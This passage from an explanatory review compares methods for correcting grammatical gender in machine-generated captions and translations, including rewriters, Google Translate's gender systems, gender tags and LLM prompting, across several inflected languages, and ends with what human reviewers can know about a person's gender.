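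That French example comes from *GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025), which also cites experiments on whether masculine grammar makes people think of men. In one, German speakers asked to name a celebrity were more likely to name a man when the question used a masculine noun meant to cover everyone. Unlike *vyakti*, though, such nouns usually have a feminine counterpart, as *danseur* ("dancer") has *danseuse*, so the experiments are weak evidence that *baiṭhā* after *vyakti* would mislead anyone. A program that checks corrected captions shouldn't treat every masculine or feminine ending as indicating the person's gender, or it would reject correct neutral captions in all of these languages.

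### Two people in one sentence

A caption may describe two people and be wrong about only one of them. Researchers at Apple worked on a similar problem in translation, where an English sentence leaves the gender of several people open. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, use the sentence "The secretary was angry with the boss", which has four correct Spanish versions:

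- *El secretario estaba enojado con el jefe.* (both men)
- *El secretario estaba enojado con la jefa.* (male secretary, female boss)
- *La secretaria estaba enojada con el jefe.* (female secretary, male boss)
- *La secretaria estaba enojada con la jefa.* (both women)

Earlier systems offered only the first and last, because they changed the gender of the whole sentence at once. With n people there are 2ⁿ versions, so writing each one separately soon becomes impractical. Garg and colleagues write a single sentence that contains both forms wherever they differ:

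```
[El secretario / La secretaria] estaba [enojado / enojada] con [el jefe / la jefa]
```

They then link each pair to a person in the English sentence. The first two pairs belong to the secretary and the third to the boss. Someone who chooses "female" for the secretary gets *la secretaria* and *enojada* together, and the wording for the boss doesn't change. Without the links, a program could combine *el secretario* with *enojada*.

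Words that must agree in gender can be far apart in a sentence. In another of their examples, a lawyer tries to keep his child, "who is a gangster", safe from the judge. The Spanish word *gángster* has the same form for both genders, but its article changes, so the child's gender determines the choice between *hijo* and *hija* ("son" and "daughter") and, later, between *un* and *una*. The lawyer has no alternative forms because "his" already indicates his gender.

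To build such sentences from ordinary translations, the system first marks the people whose gender the English does not specify. It then produces an all-masculine and an all-feminine version of the translation, lines the two up to find where they differ, and uses another trained model to link each difference to a person.

### Keeping the other words fixed

The second step is a form of post-hoc correction, and Garg and colleagues designed it so that nothing except gender can change. They collected gender variants of words from the online dictionary Wiktionary and from their own data, and allowed the system to choose only among versions of the original translation built from those variants. For the feminine version, the system looks for

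y_F = argmax p(y | x_F), with y in I(y_B)

Here y_B is the original translation, and I(y_B) is the set of all versions that differ from it only in gender forms. x_F is the English sentence with a female tag on every person whose gender is open. A translation model that the researchers trained on tagged sentences computes the probability p, and the system picks the version with the highest p.

In *El secretario estaba enojado con el jefe*, both articles, *secretario*, *enojado* and *jefe* have two forms each, so there are 2⁵ = 32 versions. Only the four listed above are grammatical. The restriction therefore preserves the wording but doesn't guarantee gender agreement. Some of the 32 candidates contain *El secretaria*, and the system avoids them only because a good translation model gives them a low probability.

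LIBRA has no such restriction, so it could turn a baseball uniform into a blue shirt while correcting a caption's gender. A caption corrector built like the Apple system could not change the uniform, but it also could not remove a suit and tie that aren't in the image.

The bench caption would need a longer list of variants, because *hombre* and *persona* are different words, not forms of the same word. If the list allowed *hombre*, *mujer* and *persona* in that position, and two forms for *sentado* and for each of the two articles, there would be 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 candidates, three of them grammatical. Garg and colleagues produced only masculine and feminine versions but suggest adding neutral terms to the list in this way.

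### How often it worked

The best earlier system for comparison was a rewriter that changes the gender of a whole sentence. It came with a test set that Microsoft researchers Rarrick, Naik and colleagues released in *GATE* (2023). They made the set linguistically varied because existing rewriters handled too few kinds of sentence. The table gives each system's precision, the share of its rewrites that were right, and recall, the share of required rewrites that it got right.

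| Language and direction | GATE precision | GATE recall | Apple precision | Apple recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, masculine to feminine | 95% | 40% | 89.6% | 69.2% |
| Spanish, feminine to masculine | 97% | 50% | 94.5% | 73.7% |
| French, masculine to feminine | 91% | 27% | 89.3% | 72.5% |
| French, feminine to masculine | 97% | 28% | 96.1% | 79.3% |
| Italian, masculine to feminine | 91% | 32% | 78.7% | 58.8% |
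| Italian, feminine to masculine | 96% | 47% | 92.0% | 75.1% |

Of 100 Spanish sentences that need to go from masculine to feminine, the GATE rewriter would correct 40, get about 2 wrong and leave the other 58 unchanged. The Apple system would correct 69, get about 8 wrong and leave 23 unchanged. Which system is better depends on whether someone checks the output. A missed sentence still has the old gender, while a bad rewrite may have the new gender in one word and the old one in another. A bad rewrite is probably easier for a Spanish speaker to notice, but it's an error the rewriter introduced.

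Precision fell most for Italian, probably because the researchers had no Italian training data and relied on what the model had learned from the other languages. The method still worked somewhat, which is encouraging for other languages without training data.

In all three languages, both systems had lower recall when changing masculine to feminine than the reverse. This is a problem for captions because the 2018 captioner that Burns and colleagues studied got women's gender wrong far more often than men's, so most of its corrections to a specific gender would have been from masculine to feminine.

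The Apple system also has to link each pair to the right person, and in a separate test on Spanish it did so for 91.5% of pairs. About one pair in twelve would therefore change with the wrong person's gender, or fail to change with the right person's. Captions that describe only one person avoid most of this risk.

Garg and colleagues also tried a large language model, GPT-3.5, as the editor, giving it six examples and asking for the all-masculine and all-feminine versions. It was about as good as the restricted search in most languages but much worse in Russian, where it produced alternatives for only 58% of the sentences that needed them, compared with 89% for the restricted search. The paper doesn't explain why. Because GPT-3.5 could write anything, the researchers discarded edits that changed words in ways not on their list, and this check may have thrown out some good Russian rewrites.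 The results are from 2024 and the model was already ageing, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do in Russian.

The same method can prepare training data for a translation model that produces paired forms. An ordinary English–Spanish model scored 10.4 points higher on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, when judged against masculine references than against feminine ones. Training on paired forms reduced the gap to 1 point without lowering general translation quality. A captioner trained this way could let a person choose the gender by picking one form from each pair, and neither the photograph nor the word "suit" could then change the gender used in the caption.

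### Finding the words is harder than inflecting them

Arabic puts more gender into each word than Spanish does. "Prince" becomes "princess" with a new ending (*amīr*, *amīra*), but the adjective "red" changes its whole shape (*aḥmar*, *ḥamrāʾ*), and "brother" and "sister" are related but separate words. Pronouns can also attach to the end of a noun. In "your prince", the noun is masculine, but the ending for "your" depends on whether the people addressed are men or women.

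Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2022), in *User-Centric Gender Rewriting*, built a system that rewrites an Arabic sentence to suit the gender of the speaker and of the listener. It works in three steps:

1. A language model labels every word with the gender of its base and of any attached pronoun, and notes whether each refers to the speaker or the listener.
2. For each word that doesn't match the requested gender, the system looks for a replacement in its training examples, then in a program that knows Arabic word forms, and finally asks a small neural network that spells out a new form letter by letter.
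3. If there are several possible sentences, a language model picks the most natural one as a whole.

On a test set of about 16,000 sentences, the system scored 88.4 out of 100 on F₀.₅, which weights precision more heavily than recall. Dividing the job into steps made a large difference. On the development set, the system scored 88, while neural networks that rewrote the whole sentence at once scored at most 79. In earlier work with that kind of network, 68% of the errors came from leaving a gendered word unchanged.

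The researchers also found errors in 5.5% of the rewritten sentences in the development set. But 46% of the sentences in the collection have no gendered words and need no rewriting. If all the errors fell in the others, about one in ten of those had an error. In 67% of the faulty sentences, the first step had mislabelled a word. In 18% the system produced the wrong form, and in 15% it chose the wrong sentence at the end. The labelling step was right for 98.9% of words, but a sentence has about seven words, and one bad label is enough to spoil it.

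Feminine targets led to more errors here too, but only for the listener's gender. The system made 928 errors when the listener was a woman and 547 when the listener was a man. The speaker's gender made almost no difference (727 and 748 errors).

Alhafni and colleagues then used the system to correct Google Translate's output, without access to how Google Translate works. Google's Arabic translations had a BLEU score of 10.96 when the speaker and listener were both women, and 13.59 when both were men. After rewriting, the scores were 13.23 and 13.71, so correcting the finished text removed most of the disadvantage for women. Arabic has far more inflection than Spanish, which makes this strong evidence that finished text can be repaired in an inflected language. But the system handles only "I" and "you", while captions describe other people. *The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* (2022), which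 describes a web version, leaves third persons to future work.

Doyen and Todirascu replace French masculine plurals that refer to mixed groups with collective nouns. For example, *les lecteurs assidus financent le journal* ("avid readers fund the newspaper") becomes *le lectorat assidu finance le journal* ("the avid readership funds the newspaper"). *Lectorat* is masculine, but its grammatical gender doesn't depend on the gender of the readers. Because the new noun is singular, the article, adjective and verb all have to change.

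Their main system uses rules and a dictionary of 315 collective nouns. A general grammar analyser, which marks how words depend on each other, was almost useless for finding the words to change, because only about 11% of the words it picked out needed changing. Adding hand-written rules raised that to 77%, and the system found 83% of the words it should have. It then put about 75% of the related words into the right form, and adjectives and verbs caused most of the grammatical errors.

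The table shows the word error rate on 250 sentences each from French Wikipedia and the European Parliament. This rate is the number of words that someone would have to add, delete or replace to match a human rewriter's version, as a percentage of that version's length.

| Method | Wikipedia | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12.6 | 12.4 |
| Rules and dictionary | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| T5, a small model trained on the rules' output | 6.7 | 4.3 |
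| Claude 3 Opus, instructed to use collective nouns | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus, given the collective noun to use | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, correcting the rules' output | 11.3 | 9.0 |

When Claude 3 Opus, a large language model from early 2024, chose the collective noun itself, it was hardly better than doing nothing. In one sentence about a king paying his debt to the merchants of Lübeck, it replaced the merchants with "the business" (*au négoce*). When given the right noun, it did about as well as the rules and made far fewer grammatical errors. Language models also repaired drone captions well when Basak and colleagues told them which words were wrong. Correcting "man" to "persona" in a Spanish caption is like the easier French task, since whoever orders the correction has already chosen the noun.

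Asking Claude to tidy up the rules' output made it worse. In one sentence it replaced *la rébellion cachée* ("the hidden rebellion") with *les rebelles cachés* ("the hidden rebels"), which brought back the masculine plural that the correction was meant to remove. The error rate is higher partly because each sentence is compared with only one human version, so a good alternative also counts as a mistake. Still, polishing the text with a language model can undo a gender correction, just as a generator can fail to follow an edited plan.

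### When grammar isn't the problem

The Polish results look much worse than the Arabic ones, but the task is different. Wróblewska and Żuk wanted models to proofread ordinary Polish and replace masculine words used for people of any gender. "This year's Oscar winners posed on the red carpet" has a masculine adjective, noun and verb in Polish. The inclusive version gives both the masculine and feminine forms of each, or uses a shorthand such as *laurea\*ci/tki* for "winners".

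Bielik-11B was the best of several open models trained on about 23,500 passages that linguists had rewritten. It had a precision of 73% and a recall of 65%, for a combined F₁ score of 68.7. The score covers only the words that differ from the original, so a model can't raise it by copying the rest of the passage correctly. Nearly all the trained models had higher precision than recall, and their most typical failure was to leave masculine words that they should have changed.

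Before training, the same model scored 0.5. This doesn't show that a language model without special training can't inflect Polish, because the untrained models also reworded much of the text, and every unnecessary new word lowered their scores. Few would have produced the expected notation without instructions, though even with guidelines in the prompt, no untrained model scored above 4. All of the models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to large commercial models.

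A proofreader also has to work out whom each masculine noun refers to, which the grammar doesn't show. Wróblewska and Żuk give the example of patients who rate a clinic. For an eye clinic, the sentence should mention both male and female patients, but for a women's clinic, only the feminine noun is right. Their linguists, all native speakers, generally found the grammatical changes easy, but each marked only 87% to 90% of the words that the other changed. In captioning, someone who looks at the photograph can settle whom the noun refers to before the rewriter starts. The rewriter then mostly has to fix grammatical agreement, and the Polish score probably understates how well a trained model would do on that task alone.

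### What a rewriter gives up

Changing word endings is sometimes not enough to make a sentence gender-neutral. In the Italian sentence *Tutti i senatori sono stati informati* ("All the senators have been informed"), almost every word is masculine. *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) offers *Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione* ("Every member of the Senate has received the information"). This version has a new subject and a new verb, so a search restricted to inflections could not find it.

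A rewriter with more freedom can change more by accident. Piergentili and colleagues therefore used another language model to check how many of 750 Italian sentences came out neutral, and BERTScore to measure how close each stayed to the original in meaning. BERTScore compares sentences using the numbers a language model assigns to their words. Neutral versions by professional writers scored 93.3 on average.

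At its best, GPT-4.1 made 89% of the sentences neutral with a BERTScore of 93.2, about as faithful to the originals as the professionals were. The weaker models mostly left gendered words in place. When the researchers trained some of them on 163,000 pairs of gendered and neutral sentences, most produced more neutral text but also began to invent content. Training only on the half of the pairs whose two sentences were most similar stopped the inventions, but the models then neutralised fewer sentences. These pairs had an average score of 97.0, which means they were closer to each other than the professionals' rewrites were to the originals, so the models may have learned to change too little.

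GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models probably do better. Its result can't be compared directly with the 2024 figures for Spanish, French and Italian, because those systems swapped masculine and feminine forms instead of making the wording neutral. The test also didn't measure grammar separately, so an otherwise good rewrite with one wrong ending could have passed. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that a finished sentence in an inflected language is too difficult to correct.

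Chandu and colleagues were right to expect word-substitution filters to have trouble in inflected languages, but if they meant every kind of post-processing, they were wrong. A rewriter can repair the grammatical agreement if it has a capable language model, or training data and grammatical tools for each language. Someone also has to decide which errors are worse, because a rewriter that changes more sentences leaves fewer people with the wrong gender but breaks or rewords more sentences that were fine.

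Writing the sentence afresh, as a captioner does from an edited plan, doesn't reliably avoid these difficulties. Savoldi, Negri and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, tested language models that translated from English into Spanish, German, Italian and Greek. The models could recognise when a neutral translation was appropriate, but they did not consistently produce one. They often wrote gendered forms even though they were writing from scratch and had no wrong endings to repair. A plan that contains "person" would help by supplying a neutral noun, but giving a rewriter the same word would help just as much.

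## Setting gender before translation, and why Google moved to rewriting

Chandu and colleagues never ran plan editing and post-hoc correction on the same captions, but translation software offers a close comparison. Turkish uses one pronoun, *o*, for both "he" and "she", so a program that translates *O bir doktor* into English has to choose between "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". Someone can specify the gender before the program translates, much as an editor changes "man" to "woman" in a plan, or a second program can change "he" to "she" afterward. Google has built both kinds of system and published results.

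Setting gender in advance is probably harder in captioning than in translation. A translator starts from a complete sentence, which determines almost everything the translation should contain, whereas a captioner's plan may be no more than "man, sit, bench". The Turkish sentence also contains no evidence of the doctor's gender beyond the job stereotype. A photograph often contains more evidence, which can still influence the caption after the plan is edited. Results from translation therefore probably overstate how well plan editing would work for captions.

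### Requesting a gender in advance

Google Translate used to give only "he" for the doctor and only "she" for a nurse. In December 2018, it began to offer both versions. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes the system behind the change, which worked in three steps:

1. A classifier judged whether the Turkish sentence left a person's gender open, as about 10% of Turkish queries did. A list of pronouns would not have been enough, because *Biliyor mu?* can mean "does he know?" or "does she know?" without containing a pronoun.
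2. The translation model received the sentence three times: once with a marker in front requesting a male version, once with a marker requesting a female version, and once with no marker.
3. A final check confirmed that each version had the requested gender and that the two differed in nothing else.

The model produced the requested gender 99% of the time, but users saw both versions for only about 60% of eligible sentences. One pair failed the check because the first translation had "really" where the second had "actually". The user got only the default translation, even though both had the right pronoun. Google had trained the model on separate sets of masculine and feminine sentences, so requesting a different gender could also change words unrelated to gender.

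### Rewriting the first translation

Google replaced this system in April 2020. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, attributes the low recall to the mismatched pairs, which left up to 40% of eligible sentences with only one translation. The new system translates the sentence once. If the translation specifies a gender that the original doesn't, a rewriter changes it to the other gender to produce a second version. As before, a final check confirms that only the gender has changed. Because the second version is made from the first, other words, such as "really", normally stay the same.

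To train the rewriter, Google had a program swap the gendered pronouns in a large collection of English sentences. Some swaps have more than one possible result. For example, "her" can become "him" or "his". In those cases, a language model picked the most natural sentence. A small network trained on the resulting millions of sentence pairs produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

Google measured the improvement as "bias reduction", the relative fall in the share of translations that choose a gender the original does not specify. For Turkish to English, bias reduction rose from 60% with the 2018 method to 95% with the 2020 rewriter. For every 100 such translations Google Translate originally produced, the 2018 system would still produce 40 and the 2020 system 5. The reduction was at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, which Google added at the same time. Adding them was easier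 because the rewriter worked on the English output, so Google no longer had to train a classifier for each source language.

### Why captions are a different case

According to Google, the marker and the rewriter both produced the requested gender 99% of the time. The older marker system fell short because it had to produce two translations that matched word for word apart from gender. A single caption doesn't have to meet that requirement. If someone changes "man" to "woman" in a plan and the new caption also says "bench" instead of "seat", the correction has still worked.

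The extra changes would matter if someone had already checked the rest of the caption. Writing a new sentence from the edited plan could alter words that person had approved, so they would have to reread the whole caption. A rewriter followed by Google's final check would leave those words unchanged. Extra changes would also matter in a tool that shows male, female and neutral captions side by side, because any difference other than gender would distract the user.

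Google's switch to rewriting also isn't evidence that rewriting works better in inflected languages, where many words have to agree, because the rewriter only handled translations into English. Swapping pronouns is enough to make training pairs in English, but not in Spanish. When Google launched gender choices for English-to-Spanish translation in April 2020, it used the 2018 approach, which sets the gender before translating. Johnson does not explain this choice, but the difficulty of making Spanish training pairs may have been one reason.

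It is unclear which method Google uses now. According to its help page, Google Translate offers feminine and masculine versions of single words in several languages, and of short phrases and sentences in fewer, but the page doesn't explain how the system produces them. Google has since added its Gemini language model to Translate to handle idioms and slang better. The first release covered English and nearly 20 other languages, including Spanish and German, according to Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost*. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply* (Sheets, 2026) adds that Translate can suggest alternative wordings and explain when to use each. A system like this could take a gender request in plain words, without a marker or a separate rewriter.

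Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* argues that running a rewriter for each request adds delay, so the company's Translate app instead uses the paired forms developed by Garg and colleagues for Spanish, French and Portuguese.

### Tags that affect the wrong person

A skeleton of nouns and verbs doesn't mark a doctor's gender. "Doctor, sit, bench" is enough for an English caption, but a Spanish caption must use *médico* or *médica*, and an editor could only specify which by adding a noun such as "woman" to the skeleton. Translation researchers have tried attaching the gender to the word itself.

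*Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2020) puts gender tags on single words in English sentences before translating them into Spanish and German. It uses WinoMT, a test set of 3,888 sentences that each mention two people, usually by occupation. In one, a developer argues with a designer "because she did not like the design". "She" refers to the developer, so the word "developer" gets a feminine tag. "Designer" gets no tag because the sentence does not reveal the designer's gender.

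The researchers taught an existing translation model to use the tags by training it briefly on a few hundred artificial sentences, such as "the trainer finished the work". They compared several versions of these sentences. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of people like the developer whose gender was translated correctly. Spread is how many percentage points more often the other person's gender matched the developer's.

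| Extra training sentences | German accuracy | German spread | Spanish accuracy | Spanish spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | – | 49.6 | – |
| One person, pronoun but no tag | 82.3 | 27.4 | 66.3 | 29.7 |
| One person, tag and pronoun | 81.7 | 26.6 | 69.0 | 26.4 |
| One person, tag only | 84.1 | 24.2 | 70.9 | 13.2 |
| Two people with different tags | 77.4 | 1.1 | 80.6 | 0.3 |
| Bare pairs of tagged occupations | 80.6 | 2.0 | 83.1 | 8.7 |

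After training on sentences about one person, the model tended to apply the tag to everyone, even when the tag was the only sign of gender and came directly after the word it applied to. Training on two people with different genders almost eliminated the problem, though it also reduced accuracy somewhat in German. A captioner that writes from plans could develop the same fault if most of its training captions describe one person. Correcting the man on the bench to a woman might then also change the gender of the person beside her.

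A language model could also produce the tags by working out which person the pronoun referred to, and it agreed with the human labels in 84% of sentences. For the Spanish model trained on sentences with two people, using these automatic tags lowered accuracy only from 80.6% to 77.7%.

But this experiment, the most careful early test of gender tags, combined a request in the input with a correction of finished text. The tagged model could only choose among versions of the original system's translation that differed in their gender forms, a restriction similar to the one Garg and colleagues later used. This avoided the unrelated changes that held back Google's first system, and a separate measure of general translation quality fell by at most 0.3 points. A caption corrector could also combine the two, by taking "woman" from an edited plan and using it to choose the endings in the existing sentence.

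### Telling a language model each person's gender

Large language models can take the same information in ordinary words. In *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) added notes to the translation prompt, such as an instruction to use "she/her" for a named person. They gave the models no examples or extra training.

One test used TED talk sentences whose translation depends on the speaker's gender, and the prompt included that gender. The table gives the results for ChatGPT 3.5.

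| | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, gender not stated | 54.0% | 56.7% | 51.9% |
| Accuracy, gender stated | 96.5% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Gendered words that the measure could check | 77.1% | 64.9% | 63.9% |

This is strong evidence that a generator can write correctly gendered text in an inflected language when given the gender first. NLLB-200, a conventional translation model, did much worse, reaching 72% to 78% when the sentence began with the added word "male" or "female". Google's marker worked far better, probably because Google had trained its model to use it and needed only English output.

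The accuracy figures are somewhat too high because they leave out words that the measure could not match to a reference translation. If the reference has *profesora* and the model writes *maestra*, another word for a female teacher, the measure skips it. Lee and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the gender in Spanish translations from GATE, the test set that Garg and colleagues also used. For sentences with one person of unspecified gender, it rated ChatGPT correct in 94.7% of the cases that the ordinary measure covered, 79.9% of the others, and 90.6% overall.

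On the same collection, the restricted search by Garg and colleagues made 69% to 74% of the required Spanish rewrites correctly. This is the closest the evidence comes to a direct comparison in an inflected language, and it favours stating the gender first. The comparison is weak, though, because Lee and colleagues judged each person's gender in a freely worded translation, while the rewriter had to preserve the other words and left many sentences unchanged. The two methods also used different models.

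ChatGPT followed the gender instruction less often for women than for men. On GATE, it did so at least 96% of the time for men in all three languages, but for women 92% of the time in Spanish, 81% in French and 78% in Italian. Without an instruction, about nine in ten of its gendered words were masculine, a tendency the instruction for women seems to have had to overcome.

Sentences about two people caused interference. When the requested genders differed, accuracy for women was up to 24 points lower than when both people had the same gender. Lee and colleagues examined this further with WinoMT, always asking for the second person to have the opposite gender to the one whose pronoun appears. These are ChatGPT's accuracies, in percent:

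| Gender stated in the prompt | Spanish, person with pronoun | Spanish, other person | Italian, person with pronoun | Italian, other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.4 | 41.6 | 49.6 | 38.5 |
| Other person only | 39.2 | 93.9 | 37.0 | 76.8 |
| Both | 84.3 | 91.1 | 63.2 | 74.5 |

Stating only the designer's gender made the developer's gender wrong more often, even though the English sentence already contained "she". Stating both people's genders gave the best balance. Some of the errors may be excusable, because Lee and colleagues found that the pronoun in a few sentences could refer to either person. The lesson for plan editing is still to give the gender of everyone in the caption, including the people whose gender was already right.

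ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. ChatGPT 3.5's Spanish results already suggest that grammatical agreement was becoming a minor problem for language models given a clear instruction.

### When the gender is only implied

Models do much worse when they have to find the gender in a sentence themselves. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example collected from ChatGPT in September 2025. The English text referred to a housekeeper as "he" and a farmer as "she", but the Italian translation used the feminine *la governante* for the housekeeper and the masculine *il contadino* for the farmer.

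Ordinary accuracy can hide this problem. A model that made every housekeeper female and every farmer male would be right about half the time on a balanced test without using the pronouns. Manna and colleagues therefore gave models pairs of WinoMT sentences that differed only in whether the pronoun was "he" or "she", and counted a pair as correct only if both translations had the right gender. They also replaced the pronouns with "they" to see which gender each model chose by default.

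They tested three related models with seven billion parameters each. Llama 2 is a general language model, TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on translated and other text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase further trained to follow translation instructions.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Both sentences right | Masculine when gender is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
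| TowerBase | 47.4% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

The best of these was no better than mBART, an older translation system of a different design, which got 38.5% of the pairs right. The scores slightly understate accuracy because the automatic analysis found no gender in 9% to 13% of the translations from the ordinary test and counted them as errors. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't show how well today's leading systems translate.

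The researchers also measured how strongly each model connected the translated occupation to the word "she". In the most responsive part of the network, the connection grew from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase, but TowerBase's translations were no better. Translations improved only in TowerInstruct, where the connection was barely stronger, at 0.19. A model can therefore register the correct gender and still use the wrong one in its translation. Manna and colleagues caution that these measurements show correlation, not causation.

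These results matter most for plans that give a person's gender separately from the noun. If the skeleton has "farmer" and the gender appears elsewhere in the plan, the generator has to connect the two, which these models failed to do. If an editor puts "woman" in the skeleton, the generator only has to translate it as *donna*, because the noun carries the gender.

*Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) also found similar errors in translation from German, which often marks gender on the noun. In one example, the German sentence made clear that a manager was a woman, but Google Translate referred to her as a man. Most of the systems showed bias, although GPT-4o mini, the only large language model tested, did better than the conventional systems.

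In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) examined Italian translations by mBART and TowerInstruct and found too many masculine forms and inconsistent feminine ones. One Italian version they quote, of "you're still dry, you're just being nice", uses a feminine form for a person in the first half (*asciutta*) and a masculine form for the same person in the second (*il bravo*). So a generator that writes a new sentence, as it would from an edited plan, does not always make the words agree in gender.

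### Naming the gender before translating

A model can also write down a person's gender before it translates, which is the closest equivalent in translation to a captioner's plan. Lee and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on two-sentence passages, where the first sentence reveals the gender of someone in the second. They gave the model worked examples that list the person and the pronouns before the translation.

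When the gender was written down before translation, accuracy for women averaged 85% across Spanish, French and Italian, compared with 82% when the examples went straight to the translation. When the researchers supplied the gender themselves, without any examples, accuracy was 88%. This last result is more encouraging for plan editing, because an edit is meant to supply information that the model lacks or has got wrong.

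Reasoning about gender helps only if the text contains a clue. In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) translated sentences into English from six languages without gendered pronouns, including Turkish, Finnish and Persian. One of their Indonesian sentences describes Isabella, who likes sport, and Ali, who likes music, then adds that *dia* ("he" or "she") wants to become a professional athlete. GPT-4 chose the right pronoun in 89% of sentences with such a clue.

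GPT-4 did badly when nothing in the text indicated gender. In sentences that invited a stereotype, such as one about which of two rivals runs faster, it used "he" in 60% of cases and "she" in 22%. Google Translate used "he" in 75%. The expected answer was "one", as in "One runs faster". This is an unusual standard, since many English speakers would write "they". But accepting "they" as well would not have changed the result much, because GPT-4 used "they" in only 13% of cases and "one" in 2%.

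Training largely fixed this. After Zahraei and Emami trained mBART on a few thousand such sentences, it chose a neutral pronoun in 93% of the cases that invited a stereotype, up from under 1%, though general translation quality fell slightly. The GPT-4 version tested dates from June 2023, so its figures are mostly of historical interest, but the contrast suggests that a model's failure to write neutrally can be a learned default rather than a limit on its ability.

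### Asking for a neutral sentence

Changing "man" to "person" means the generator must produce neutral wording, which has proved harder to obtain in inflected languages than the correct masculine or feminine form. Saunders and colleagues tested a neutral tag alongside masculine and feminine ones. Because Spanish and German have no widely accepted neutral endings, the researchers invented placeholders. Their best version produced the neutral form for 56.5% of the tagged people in Spanish and 27.3% in German. The model had seen few of these words with the new endings, so the results are better evidence about unfamiliar forms than about a common noun like *persona*.

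Asking for inclusive language in a prompt can also worsen translations that don't need it. In *FairTranslate* (2025), language models translated English sentences into French in male, female and inclusive versions. More detailed prompts improved the inclusive translations but generally made the male and female ones worse. The captioning instructions that Lin and colleagues tested had a similar side effect, which editing a single plan avoids.

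Savoldi and colleagues tested more directly whether having a model write down its decision before translating leads to a neutral sentence. Their test set has 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament for each of four target languages. Half state someone's gender and half don't. One sentence in the second half mentions "pensioners", which is usually translated into Spanish as the masculine *los pensionistas* but could be translated as the neutral *las personas pensionistas*. They had five open models label each English sentence "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly.

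The models labeled sentences well, with average scores of 0.88 to 0.94 out of 1, balanced across the two kinds of sentence. Their translations were almost always gendered after a "gendered" label, but often after a "neutral" one too. For many combinations of model and language, the translation was neutral less than half the time after a "neutral" label. The largest model, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, did best overall. Results were better for Spanish and German than for Italian and Greek, and they improved when the prompt included guidelines for neutral writing.

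To find out why, the researchers estimated how much each part of the input contributed to Qwen's translations. The label "neutral" contributed about as much when the translation turned out gendered as when it turned out neutral, so it did not seem to determine the result. The guidelines and the examples of neutral translations contributed more than the label. This is evidence against plans that only record a decision, such as putting a "gender unknown" label beside a person in a caption.

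An edited skeleton gives the generator more information than a label does, because it contains the word "person" and not just an instruction to be neutral. There are many ways to make a sentence neutral. When three professional translators neutralised the same 100 ambiguous and 100 gendered sentences, all three chose identical wording in only 11% of cases in Spanish and 9% in German. A model given only a label has to choose the wording itself, whereas the skeleton already supplies the noun, so the generator only has to make the other words agree with it.

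## What a human corrector can know and do

Putting "woman" or "person" into a skeleton helps only if the word is right, and not everyone who could edit a caption knows which word to choose. The person in the photograph knows their own gender, and whoever posts it often knows too or can ask. Either of them could tell the system the gender before it writes anything, or edit the skeleton or the finished sentence before the caption appears. A paid reviewer could also edit the skeleton or the sentence, but usually has only the photograph to go on. Readers normally receive only the finished sentence. Sighted readers can compare it with the photograph, but blind readers, who hear it through a screen reader (software that reads on-screen text aloud), have to rely on it unless they already know who is in the photograph.

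### What a photograph leaves out

Reviewers judge gender from clothes, hair, faces and bodies, which show how people look but not how they identify. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, compare how Facebook and two museums decide what alt text should mention about people. They distinguish doubts about whether software recognises something accurately from doubts about whether a picture can show it at all. Software can learn to recognise wheelchairs because they are visible. It can also learn to predict whom onlookers will call a woman, but even perfect predictions would not reveal anyone's gender identity.

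Human reviewers have some advantages over software. They can notice that they are unsure of someone's gender, look for a page where that person describes themselves, or write to the person and ask. A reviewer who skips these steps is guessing from appearance, as the software does.

Wrong guesses can hurt. For *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett, Gleason and colleagues interviewed 25 screen-reader users, all of them non-binary, transgender, or people of color, about how they wanted image descriptions to present them and other people. Nine of the 11 who were non-binary or transgender said other people's wrong assumptions had affected them badly. One of them, Aqua, spent a lot of time teaching people to write image descriptions, and some of those people then misgendered Aqua in the descriptions they wrote. Another, Creo, is neither a man nor a woman, but Microsoft's Seeing AI app sometimes described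 Creo as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man.

A reviewer who changed "man" to "woman" in Creo's caption would replace one wrong word with another. Scores based on COCO's labels would not reflect the mistake, because those labels also come from onlookers. People might also believe the reviewer's mistake more readily than the app's. All 25 participants said that human-written descriptions most encouraged them to engage with an image, and they generally distrusted descriptions written by AI.

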